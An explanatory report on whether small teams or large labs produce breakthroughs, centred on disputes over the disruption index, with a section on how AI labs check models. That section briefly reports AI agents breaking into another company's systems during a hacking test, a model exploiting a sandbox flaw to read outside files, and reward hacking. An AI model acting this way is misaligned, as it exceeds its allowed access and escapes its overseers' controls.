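# Small teams and large labs: who makes breakthroughs and who catches safety failures

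## What counts as a small team, a large lab, a breakthrough and a check?

Scientists and historians have long asked whether breakthroughs are more likely to come from a few people or from many, and whether a larger group is more likely to notice a mistake or a danger before it does harm. Both questions matter for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies with thousands of employees compete with much smaller ones and an unnoticed flaw can reach millions of users.

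Researchers increasingly work in teams. In 1955 the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors; by 2000 it had 3.5. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. The arts and humanities were the exception, with single authors still writing over 90% of papers. Expensive equipment may account for some of the growth in physics or biology, but mathematicians need very little of it.

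The economist Benjamin Jones has proposed that teams grow because of a "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they reach the edge of a field, and most cope by specialising. Each person then masters a shrinking share of the whole, so a problem that crosses several specialisms needs several people. In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) agree that teams ease the burden, but add that teamwork also pushes the frontier further beyond any single researcher's reach. They argue that the burden lifts during a scientific revolution, when newcomers can reach the frontier quickly, as they did in the quantum physics of the 1920s. Jones's explanation fits the growth of teams in mathematics better than the cost of equipment does, but cheaper communication or a change in customs about whom to list as an author could also explain larger teams.

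### Authors, project groups and organisations

A team is the people who did one piece of work together, and researchers usually measure its size by counting authors. An author list records credit, which only roughly matches who did the work. It can leave out the engineer who kept the machines running and include a head of department who did little. Citation studies use it anyway because databases hold author lists for tens of millions of papers.

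A project group is everyone who works towards one product, such as a new AI model, and it often contains several teams with separate tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six AI models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, names "K2 Team" as its author on the first page and lists the contributors at the back. The first page therefore doesn't show how many people built the models.

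The organisation that employs all these people is larger again, and its size depends on which staff are counted. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset on the leading developers, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. It has separate staff counts for the whole company, its AI division, a single division or type of job, and contractors. The first two counts are the same for a company that works only on AI, such as OpenAI, which had 52 employees in 2016, but they are very different for Google.

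A small lab is an AI developer with at most a few hundred staff, however much money it has raised. A large lab has thousands of staff and spends billions of dollars a year on compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Some developers fall between the two. Team size and lab size vary separately, and well-known AI papers fill all four combinations:

| | Small lab | Large lab |
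|---|---|---|
| Small team | Four authors at OpenAI: the first GPT language model (2018) | Eight authors at Google: the Transformer, the design behind today's language models (2017) |
| Large team | 31 authors at OpenAI: GPT-3 (2020) | Hundreds of contributors at Google: the first Gemini models (2023) |

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, had eight authors. They were a small team, but they worked with the computers, software and colleagues of one of the world's largest companies. The paper is therefore evidence for small teams but not for small labs. Similarly, a study showing that small teams do better would not show that small labs do.

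### Three ways to measure a breakthrough

A breakthrough is a result that changes what other people in a field do next. Historians can usually recognise one in hindsight, but comparing millions of papers requires a numerical measure. Researchers mostly use citations, novelty or disruption.

A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that refer to it, and it measures attention. In the 1950s, single authors were more likely than teams to write the most-cited papers. By 2000, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. But people also cite papers because they are useful. Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on measuring protein is still among the most cited in molecular biology, largely because laboratories still use its method.

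Novelty is how unusual a paper's combination of sources is, and researchers can calculate it from the reference list on the day the paper appears. A paper that cites both a leading sociology journal and *Physical Review Letters*, a physics journal, scores high because few papers cite the two together.

The disruption index, or D, measures on a scale from -1 to +1 whether a work displaced the sources it built on or added to them. A work scores higher when later papers cite it without citing its sources, and lower when they cite both. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which made a rival model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey obsolete within a year, scores 0.96.

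These measures can disagree because they record different things. Citations measure how much influence a paper had, and D measures what kind. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) makes this distinction to test the two separately. For example, the first laboratory observation of Bose-Einstein condensation, a state of matter that appears close to absolute zero, won the leader of its team a share of a Nobel Prize. But it confirmed and extended existing physics, and specialists in these measures use it as a standard example of work that does not disrupt.

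*Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2023) found the same split among 2.1 million papers in computer science and physics, ranked by D and by citations. The most cited papers tended to be less disruptive. The most disruptive papers received far more than their share of citations in computer science and slightly less than their share in physics. The study counted citations over the first five years only, which works against ideas that are slow to catch on, as disruptive ideas often are.

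Novelty and disruption scores are not interchangeable, and studies disagree about how they are related. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundation of computer science, has seven references, all to mainstream logic and mathematics. It therefore scores as conventional on novelty, but its D of 0.71 is far above the cutoff of about 0.3 for the top 1% of papers. Across 41 million papers, Li, Lin and Wu found that those drawing on more unusual sources were less disruptive on average. They also compared 2,461 pairs of earlier and later versions of the same work, and disruption fell slightly when the later version drew on more unusual sources. Later versions often cite more works as well, which may account for part of the drop. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) had reported that novelty and disruption rise together in most fields.

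Some evidence suggests that D matches expert opinion. Li, Lin and Wu drew on a survey in which 20 researchers named 190 papers, some that developed existing ideas and some that broke with them. Given a random paper of each kind, D ranks the two correctly 83% of the time. But the survey asked for papers that departed from earlier work, so the agreement shows that D detects departures, not that every breakthrough is a departure.

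These measures are also harder to apply to AI, because they all need a published paper and a lab may publish nothing about how it made its newest system. The advance then shows only in what the system can do. The closest equivalent of a breakthrough is a capability jump, an improvement in what AI can do that is clearly larger than the recent trend predicts. It usually appears first in a frontier model, one of the most capable models at the time.

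### From an idea to a released model

Developers rarely disclose their methods in full, but the K2 team released its data, code and intermediate model versions. Its account therefore shows the usual steps in some detail.

Researchers first test an idea in small experiments because the main training run is too expensive to repeat. The team trained models of several sizes, worked out how the best settings change with size, and used that rule to choose the settings for the large models. It chose its mixture of training text similarly, by predicting how each mixture would perform at full scale, because the mixture that does best in a small test can do worse than others in a large one.

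The long pre-training run came next, in which the largest K2 model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 15.1 trillion tokens of text. It then trained on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens to learn to handle much longer documents. In post-training, the team trained five specialised copies of the model on tasks such as searching for information and using software tools, with a program to score each attempt, and merged the copies into one model. The team ran tests at every stage. When it found that the merged model struggled with unfamiliar formats, it added a last round of training to fix this. A safety evaluation came at the end.

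Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget of about $5 billion in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that spent $216 million and $141 million over comparable periods of a year. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the MiniMax share falls to about 12% without one family of video models, but all three companies spent more on this other work than on the final training runs.

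Checks can happen at any point on this path. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and can test each one, and some now test a model before letting their own staff use it.

### What a check is for

A check may have to catch a wrong result, a software bug, a dangerous model behaviour or a bad release decision, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

Results can be wrong because of chance, an unfair comparison, or a leaked test. In 2026 OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the model might have seen the test material during training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

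A run can continue and produce plausible numbers despite a bug in the code that trains or tests the model. In training by trial and reward, a fault in the practice environment can let a model collect the reward without doing the task. Developers call this reward hacking, and the K2 team audited its models for it.

A model's dangerous behaviour can do damage long before release. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to tighten its controls. By the time Astra came out, OpenAI had also introduced an evaluation that can block a model from internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

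Internal oversight means the people and procedures inside a lab that test models, review decisions and can delay or stop a release. The definition includes that power because a lab can test a model well and still make a bad decision, by releasing it despite the results or before they are in. More testing doesn't help in those cases, so someone needs the authority to refuse.

An independent check is a review by someone who did not do the work and does not answer to those who did. A colleague from another team meets the first condition but may fail the second if both teams report to a manager who wants the model released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one under which the relevant research or product teams review the remaining risk. Other reviewers join "as needed", and a leadership team then approves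 the release or asks for more work. The paper gives the policy 75% for its decision procedure but criticizes it for providing too little detail on who decides and when. The reviewers under such a policy could be the people who built the model, and the lab would then have oversight but no independent check.

Outside evaluators come closer to the definition of a check, but the lab still controls much of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company's own staff ran most of the tests, while outside evaluators tried different versions and contributed to the decision to launch. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic published the incident, but the company itself rated its severity as low.

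## What did the 2019 study of papers, patents and software find?

Much of the current debate about team size goes back to a 2019 *Nature* paper by Wu, Wang and Evans, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They collected 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects from GitHub. They concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones.

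The researchers scored far fewer works than they collected. They left out the third of articles that had never been cited. For patents, they wanted only the citations that applicants chose, which the patent office's data separate from examiners' citations only after 2001. Software projects have no reference lists, so the researchers counted project A as citing project B if one of A's main programmers copied B's code while working on A. That left a network of 26,900 projects, about one in 600 of those collected.

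### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the disruption index for patents, and Wu and colleagues applied it to all three kinds of work. To score a paper, they sorted later papers into three groups:

- i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

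The score is D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

Suppose that 30 later papers cite the paper but none of its sources (i), 10 cite both the paper and at least one of its sources (j), and 60 cite the sources but not the paper (k). Then D = (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 60) = 0.20. The papers in k move the score towards zero without changing its sign. If there were 160 of them, D would be 0.10. A later paper moves from i to j if it cites even one of the paper's sources. Huang and Xie argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) that this penalises large teams because they cite more references.

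Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations have very different scores on the index. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld's 1987 paper on self-organised criticality, the tendency of some systems to drift into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche, scores 0.86. Most later papers that cite it don't cite its sources. The Bose-Einstein condensation paper scores −0.58 because physicists almost always cite it alongside Bose, Einstein and other predecessors.

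Scores as far from zero as the 0.20 in the example above are rare. The 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers in the data average only 0.10, which is still in the top 2%. Because most papers score close to zero, the authors mainly reported percentiles, which rank each work against all the others. A small difference in D can shift a paper's percentile a lot. For example, the average review article scores −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, and the average original article that it reviews scores 0.0008, at the 77th.

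### Small teams disrupted more, and large teams drew more citations

In all three datasets, disruption fell steadily as teams grew, while the median number of citations rose.

| | Collected | Scored | Years of the scored works | Fall in disruption percentile from 1 to 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 42 million | 24.2 million | 1954–2014 | 70 points |
| Patents | 5 million | 2.5 million | 2002–2014 | 30 points |
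| Software | 16 million | 26,900 | 2011–2014 | 50 points |

Few teams have close to 50 people. Teams of one to ten produced 98% of the papers and 99% of the patents and software. John Walsh, a sociologist who studies innovation, told The Conversation he found it interesting that the effect appears even within this range.

If team size made no difference, 5% of papers from teams of every size would be among the most disruptive 5%. The actual share was 8.6% for single authors, 72% above that baseline, and 1.4% for teams of ten, 72% below it. A solo paper was about six times as likely as a ten-person paper to be highly disruptive, although more than nine in ten solo papers were not. The article gives the 72% figure in the same sentence as a comparison with five-person teams, so readers can easily mistake those teams for the baseline.

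Large teams did better on citations. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely than the baseline to write a paper among the most cited 5%, while single authors did about as well as teams of five. The gap in disruption between small and large teams was widest among highly cited papers. Those written by small teams were usually among the most disruptive papers, while those written by large teams were usually among the least.

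This pattern held in every period and in 91% of the journals with more than 3,000 articles. It also held after several changes to the index, such as removing authors' citations of their own work. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists 13 such checks, although Lingfei Wu also worked on the 2019 study.

The evidence from patents and software is weaker than that from papers. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), tested the patent result with two sets of citations. Disruption fell with team size when measured with applicants' citations but rose when measured with examiners' citations. Wu, Wang and Evans preferred applicants' citations because examiners tend to cite competing technology rather than what the inventors built on. That choice is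 reasonable, but the patent result depends on it. In the software data, 69% of projects had the maximum score of 1, so the index did not distinguish between most of them.

Lin and Wu (2023), in *Small Teams Propel Fresh Ideas in Science and Technology*, used a measure that does not depend on citations. They searched 88 million papers for the first to include each concept from a standard scientific list in its title. They did much the same for new technology codes in 7 million patents. Pairs of authors were the most likely to introduce a concept, and the chance fell with each author beyond two. But the correlation with team size was −0.002 for papers and −0.03 for patents, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship. Fewer than one paper in 200 introduces a concept, which keeps any correlation small. Still, team size is almost no help in predicting whether a team's next paper will contain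 a new concept.

### Older sources and slower recognition

Wu and colleagues proposed that small and large teams use past work differently. Small teams more often built on older, less popular work, while large teams more often built on recent successes. Among single-author papers, 7.2% were in the 5% with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of papers by ten authors. In the 2017 version, they argued that a large team is very unlikely to know less of the old literature than a small one, since it has more people from more specialisms. On this view, large teams know about the older ideas but choose not to pursue them.

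The authors suggest that risk explains the choice. A large team needs a continuing stream of funding and success to pay its staff, so a failure does it more harm than it would do a small team.

Larger teams searched more broadly, but only up to a point. The novelty of a paper's combination of sources rose slowly up to about ten authors, with each extra author adding less than the one before. Beyond ten authors, novelty dropped sharply, to below that of single-author papers.

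The findings about sources and disruption are partly related. Few other papers cite obscure work, so a paper that does has few rivals for later citations, and j and k stay small. In *Small Teams Disrupt*, an account of the project, Lingfei Wu similarly argues that if disruptive papers draw more attention than their sources, and small teams write more of them, then small teams should be choosing less prominent sources. But the study found the same decline in disruption as teams grew when it counted only popular references, which suggests that obscure sources don't explain all of it.

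Recognition also came later for small teams. The study measured this with the "Sleeping Beauty" index, which is high when a paper goes almost unnoticed for years and then receives a burst of citations. On average, papers by one or two people ranked twice as high on it as papers by ten. Disruptive work was also riskier. Disruptive papers, those with a positive D, were less likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in their first 20 years, but more likely after 30. At nearly every point, they were also more likely to be among the least cited 10%.

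According to Wu and colleagues, large teams eventually build on what small teams start. They followed 2,640 highly cited papers by teams of up to three people whose recognition came late, and found that large teams wrote a growing share of the papers citing this work. But the share of all papers with three or fewer authors fell from 91% in 1954 to 37% in 2014, so a growing share of the citations to almost any old paper would have come from large teams.

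### The same people in small and large teams

People who join large teams may differ from people who work alone, so Wu and colleagues identified 38 million individual researchers and compared each person's papers with one another. Their regression used author fixed effects, which control for anything that stays constant about a person, such as talent or training. It also controlled for the year and the broad field. Disruption still fell as the team grew. The model explained much more of the variation once it included the author, so disruption depends on who does the work as well as on team size.

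The 2017 version estimates the size of the effect from 88,863 researchers with Google Scholar profiles. Each additional team member was associated with a drop in D of 0.00027. Comparing researchers only with themselves reduced the drop to 0.00018, about two-thirds as large. At the lower rate, going from one author to ten would lower D by about 0.0016, which is tiny on a scale from −1 to +1 but nearly the gap between the average review article and the average original article.

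The comparison has two weaknesses, both from the algorithm used to match papers with the same author name to individual people. In a test on researchers with verified identities, 78% of its matches were correct. It also identified people in large teams more easily, because it relied on shared co-authors.

The more serious weakness is that researchers choose a team to suit a project. A physicist might write a theoretical paper alone and then join 30 colleagues for an experiment. The authors tried to account for this by separating papers with figures, which are more often experimental, from papers without them. In the 2017 version they also used software to summarise each paper's title and abstract as 100 numbers and controlled for those, and more than 60% of the effect remained. But they recognised that this could miss differences between one person's projects. Their 2019 conclusion, that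 most of the difference appears to come from team size itself, is stronger than this evidence supports. People's small-team papers are more disruptive than their large-team papers, but this doesn't establish that adding colleagues to a given project would make it less disruptive.

Size also seems to be only part of the explanation, because among 477,702 papers that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. The researchers suggest that grant reviewers may favour safe proposals, that applicants may write with those reviewers in mind, or that a small team may lose its flexibility once it has to deliver what it promised.

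Wu and colleagues called both small and large teams "essential to a flourishing ecology of science and technology" and recommended that funders support a variety of team sizes. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to act more like venture capitalists than big banks, backing many small, separate efforts and expecting most to fail. The article does, however, give the Large Hadron Collider as an example of an experiment that needs a single huge collaboration. Owen-Smith, who helped devise the index, told The Scientist that science needs a combination of small and large teams.

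### Why computer science was an exception

Wu and colleagues found the pattern in about 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, the field to which most AI research belongs. Wu and colleagues pointed out that researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, while the study's data, from the Web of Science database, contained only journal articles. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), the database's owner had added conference papers in 2008, so the database included them but the study's data did not.

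The gap is large. *The Role of Conference Publications in CS* found that conference papers made up about two-thirds of the output of the most prolific computer scientists, and 65% of the output of recent winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. But journal articles received more citations on average, so the missing papers were not always the most influential.

Missing papers also distort the scores of those that remain, because the index can count only citations in the database. In the earlier example, i was 30, j was 10 and k was 60. Suppose one of the paper's main sources is missing because it appeared at a conference. If five of the papers in j and 30 of those in k cited none of the paper's other sources, the five would move into i and the 30 would drop out. The score would rise from its true value of 0.20 to (35 − 5) / (35 + 5 + 30), or about 0.43, even though nobody had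 changed their citations.

The exception may be due to poor data that hid small teams' advantage in computer science, or the field may really be different. The authors did not repeat the analysis with conference papers, so their study can't settle which explanation is right. Citing it as evidence that small teams make the breakthroughs in AI extends the result to a field where the authors did not find it.

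GitHub projects are closer to AI than journal articles are, but the software data cover only four years of public code, and most of the projects have the same score. The data also provide little evidence about work that needs a great deal of compute.

AI has moved even further from the study's data since 2014. In the journals that the study classed as AI, fewer than 1% of articles had more than six authors, so it had almost no large AI teams to examine. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95. Lin and colleagues also argue that small-team work often needs ten years or more to show its effect, and papers from the current era of large language models have not had that long.

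Wu and colleagues likened large teams to large businesses that prefer safe bets, but they did not test whether small companies are more disruptive than large ones. Among 21,261 patents from the five companies with the most patents, disruption still generally fell as the number of inventors rose, which suggests that a small team can keep its advantage inside a large company.

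## Is the small-team advantage real or a product of the measure?

Both sides agree that D falls as teams grow, but they disagree about why. The 2019 study attributed the fall to differences in the kind of work that small and large teams do. Its critics think much of the fall comes from the formula, because larger teams tend to cite more sources and a longer reference list lowers the score.

### How a longer reference list lowers D

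Take the earlier example of a paper with i = 30, j = 10 and k = 60, which gives D = 0.20, and suppose for simplicity that it cites a single source, A. Now suppose that it had also cited a second source, B. Ten of the 30 later papers in i also cite B, so they move to j, and i and j are now both 20. Another 50 papers cite B but neither the paper nor A, so k rises to 110. Then D = (20 − 20) / (20 + 20 + 110) = 0, although the paper's findings are the same.

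Moving papers from i to j always lowers D. A larger k only moves D towards zero, so it raises a negative score. If k had grown to 110 and no papers had changed groups, a D of 0.20 would have dropped to 0.13, but a D of −0.20 would have risen to −0.13.

Huang and Xie found a similar pattern in 47 million papers. Average D is highest among papers with the shortest reference lists, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero. They also shuffled the citations at random so that D could no longer reflect real displacement, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received almost unchanged. D still dropped by 0.014 as lists grew longer, compared with 0.0165 in the real data. About 85% of the decline can therefore arise without any difference in how disruptive the papers are.

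This bias hurts large teams only if they write longer reference lists, and the evidence on that is mixed. In every decade, single authors cited more sources on average than teams of two to five. In the 2010s, solo papers averaged 35.8 references, papers by four authors 34.7, and papers by ten or more 43.1. But solo papers are also the most likely to have very short lists, where D is highest. Age probably explains part of this, because older papers cite fewer sources and only 37% of the solo papers in the data date from the 2010s, compared with 72% of the papers by ten or more authors.

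### Citation growth or slow recognition?

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, based their criticism on this trend. Teams and reference lists both grew over the decades that the 2019 study covered, so older papers have fewer authors and higher disruption scores even if neither causes the other. The total number of citations grows by about 5% a year because researchers publish more papers and cite more sources in each. The average *Nature* article had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

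Petersen and colleagues found a natural experiment in another journal, *PNAS*. From 2011, authors could choose a long, online-only format called PNAS Plus, and the editors handled both formats the same way. The researchers compared 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015. The long articles averaged 57 references and the others 41, but the two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations. The long articles' scores were closer to zero, and the difference in the number of references accounted for the entire gap. This is good evidence that longer reference lists move scores toward zero. It doesn't show that they lower scores, because the researchers ignored the sign of D in this test.

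Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, holding reference and citation counts constant and comparing each paper with others from the same journal and year. D now rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 of a standard deviation between two authors and 25. They described this as noise, so their claim is closer to saying that team size hardly matters than that large teams are better.

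Lin and colleagues, two of whom have defended D throughout the dispute, reran Petersen and colleagues' analysis and got the same positive slope. They then changed only the citation window, which Petersen and colleagues had limited to a paper's first five years. Small teams' papers often take longer to win recognition. When Lin and colleagues compared papers of different ages, the slope turned negative at about ten years. To check that this did not come from comparing different papers, they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 twice. The slope was positive after five years of citations and negative after twenty.

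This is a good answer to Petersen and colleagues, because it keeps their controls for reference and citation counts. It also means that which teams look more disruptive depends on when D is measured. Lin and colleagues favor the longer period, arguing that D settles only once a paper and its sources stop collecting citations. That is reasonable for judging old papers, but it leaves D of little use for recent ones.

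### 320 analyses of the same papers

The two sides had used different databases, citation periods and controls, so a reader could not tell which difference mattered. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried all the combinations on one set of 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, for a total of 320 statistical models. They used four citation periods and five versions of D, which differ in how many of a paper's sources a later paper must cite before it counts in j. They ran every analysis with and without controls for citation count, reference count and the author's identity, and with and without extreme papers.

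On the same papers, the 2019 settings gave a negative effect of team size, and Petersen and colleagues' settings gave a small positive one. The contradiction therefore comes largely from the analysis, not the databases. Of the 320 models, 222 (69%) showed a statistically significant negative effect, 38 showed a significant positive one, and 60 showed no significant effect. The choices that mattered most were the version of D, the control for citation count, and whether the model compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers.

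Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the models they thought hard to justify. They kept only those that compared papers by the same author, because creative people may prefer small teams. The models also had to control for citations and use a period of at least ten years. Of the 60 models left, 58 gave a significant negative effect and none gave a significant positive one.

The effect is in the direction the 2019 study reported, but it is tiny. Each added team member lowered the disruption score, D, by 0.9% of a standard deviation on average, and by 1.5% in the model with the largest effect. The average gap between a team of two and a team of seven is about 5% of a standard deviation, or about 0.0006 on D's scale from −1 to +1. The gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was about six times as large, at 30% of a standard deviation. Someone choosing whom to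 fund would learn much more from a researcher's record than from team size.

The 2017 version of the original study compared papers by the same researcher and found that D fell by 0.00018 per added team member. The average drop across Leibel and Bornmann's 60 models was about 0.00012. The two studies differ much less on the size of the average effect than their titles suggest.

Leibel and Bornmann's models estimate average scores, so they don't test the 2019 study's most striking result, which was solo authors' lead over large teams in the top 5% of papers. Small and large teams could have similar averages and still differ among the few papers that matter most. D scores cluster so tightly around zero that the highest in the sample is nearly 70 standard deviations above the mean.

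Their sample is also narrow. They kept only papers whose sources were all in the database, about 2% of the total, and then applied further filters. About 95% of the final sample comes from the natural sciences and medicine and 1% from engineering, so little of it bears on AI.

Leibel and Bornmann left open whether to hold reference counts constant, and much of the later argument depends on that choice. Someone with a radical idea may have few predecessors to cite. For example, the physicist Jorge Hirsch cited six sources in the 2005 paper that introduced the h-index, a score for a researcher's citation record, and the paper started a new line of research. If such cases are common, short reference lists are part of how small teams disrupt, and controlling for them removes some of the real effect. If short lists mostly reflect habit or a journal's page limits, failing to control for them creates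 a false effect. Leibel and Bornmann could not decide which was true, so they ran the models both ways.

### Scoring a paper against one source at a time

Huang and Xie argued that the small-team advantage is mostly an artifact of reference-list length. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same spread of list lengths as solo papers. Before the deletion, D fell as team size grew; afterward, it rose. This reversal held for every citation period from two to 30 years, so the slow recognition of small teams' work can't explain it.

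The deletion tilts the comparison towards large teams, though. Cutting a team's list at random from 40 references to 20 may remove its main source, while a solo author's list of 20 probably includes the sources that mattered most. Every later paper that cited both the team's paper and the deleted source may then count as evidence of disruption. In the earlier example, deleting B raises the paper's score from 0 back to 0.20 even if its authors relied heavily on B. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises D mechanically, and describe the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not an estimate of a causal effect.

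Their other method leaves the lists alone. The one-reference disruption index, or 1D, scores a paper against each of its sources separately and averages the results. For each source r:

- i(r) is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not r.
- j(r) is the number that cite both.
- k(r) is the number that cite r but not the paper.

With R sources in the list, 1D = (1/R) × the sum over all r of (i(r) − j(r)) / (i(r) + j(r) + k(r)).

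In the example, the paper's score against A is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 60) = 0.20. Its score against B is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10 + 50) = 0.22, assuming the ten papers that cite B are different from the ten that cite A. The average is 0.21, so adding B hardly changes 1D, whereas it cut D from 0.20 to 0.

To find out which index is better, Huang and Xie tested both on six collections of celebrated papers, including the work behind Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. They measured each index by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen celebrated paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect index gives 1. The AUC of 1D was between 0.94 and 0.98 on all six collections, while that of D ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. On two collections, D usually ranked the celebrated paper below the ordinary one. Reference count alone had an AUC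 between 0.31 and 0.65, so 1D is not just a count of references.

Disruption rises with team size by this measure, in each of four broad domains of research and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Computer science is grouped with the physical sciences here, so the result doesn't show whether it is still an exception. The size of the rise is unclear, because the main text gives average scores of 0.19 for solo authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more, a difference of about 0.06, but the supplement puts the increase at 0.019. Depending on which figure is right, the rise is two-fifths or an eighth of the standard deviation of scores between papers.

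Huang and Xie also have evidence that doesn't rely on an index. Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same domain and decade. A few papers with very long author lists can skew such an average, but the gap is wide. The comparison shows that celebrated work tends to come from larger teams, but not that this work was disruptive, and D's defenders focused on that distinction in their reply.

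### One Nobel discovery with two opposite scores

Within weeks, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, returning to the Bose-Einstein condensation paper that had served as the standard example of work that develops a field. In 1995 one group produced the first condensate of this kind, in rubidium. The paper reports a sodium condensate more than a hundred times larger, which another group produced soon afterwards. In Lin, Yang and Wu's data, the sodium paper has a D of −0.55 but a 1D of +0.61.

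The paper's scores against individual sources show how this happens:

| Source that the sodium paper cites | Citations to the source | Score against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rubidium condensate | Over 5,000 | −0.59 |
| A parallel experiment with lithium | Over 2,000 | −0.04 |
| A magnetic trap for atoms | About 350 | +0.89 |
| An optical trap for atoms | About 150 | +0.96 |

Physicists usually cite the sodium paper together with the rubidium paper but rarely together with the descriptions of the traps. The plain average of these four scores is about +0.31. Weighting each score by its source's citations changes the average to about −0.34. The sodium paper has eight more sources in the data, but these four show that the sign of the result depends on how much weight the trap descriptions get.

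Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, had already defended giving most weight to the leading source. In a sample of 1,000 papers, a paper's most-cited reference received on average 40% of the citations to all its references, so D mainly measures whether a paper displaced its most famous predecessor. They think this is the right comparison because a breakthrough usually replaces an older answer to the same question, as light bulbs replaced candles. Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that weights sources by their citations, which might answer this objection, but their reported results use equal weights.

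Equal weighting also makes it hard for 1D to be negative. A paper's score against one of its sources falls below zero only when more than half of the later papers that cite the paper also cite that source. If 40 later papers cite a paper and one of its sources has only 15 citations in total, at most 15 of the 40 can cite both, so the score can't go below (25 − 15) / 40 = 0.25. Most reference lists contain many little-known sources like this. The more citations a paper receives, the more of its sources have too few citations to produce a negative score, so a famous paper will tend to have a high 1D whether it overturned its field or confirmed it.

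Lin, Yang and Wu checked this on 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers. D was negative for 107 of them, which marks them as developing earlier work, but 1D was positive for 106 of those. That count assumes D classified the 107 correctly, and D's reliability is in dispute. The Bose-Einstein example is more convincing because the history of the experiments supports it independently.

They also reproduced the prize test and found an AUC of 0.97 for 1D and 0.78 for D. When they used only D's distance from zero, ignoring its sign, its AUC rose to 0.89. Nobel papers are common at both extremes of D, so an index that treats strongly developing work as ordinary will miss some of them. The test measures only how well an index identifies important papers, so separating disruptive papers from developing ones doesn't improve an index's score. The sign doesn't explain the remaining 0.08 gap between D and 1D.

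Finally, they compared papers with equally long reference lists, without deleting anything. Among 9.4 million journal articles, 1D rose with list length, as Huang and Xie had conceded. If larger teams cite more sources, that alone could make them look more disruptive under 1D. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than single authors to be in the lowest 5% by D, especially teams of ten or more. This supports the first half of the 2019 title, that large teams develop. It doesn't test the second half, that small teams disrupt, because large teams could also be over-represented in the top 5%.

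### What an outside test found

Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) joined the dispute in November with *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, without an index of their own. They tested eight versions, including D and 1D, on 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020. They also tested the plain number of citations, which neither side had included. The table compares their AUCs with Huang and Xie's, which come from a different database and a longer period.

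| Collection | D, Huang and Xie | 1D, Huang and Xie | D, Zhou and colleagues | 1D, Zhou and colleagues | Citation count, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Physical Review Milestones | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
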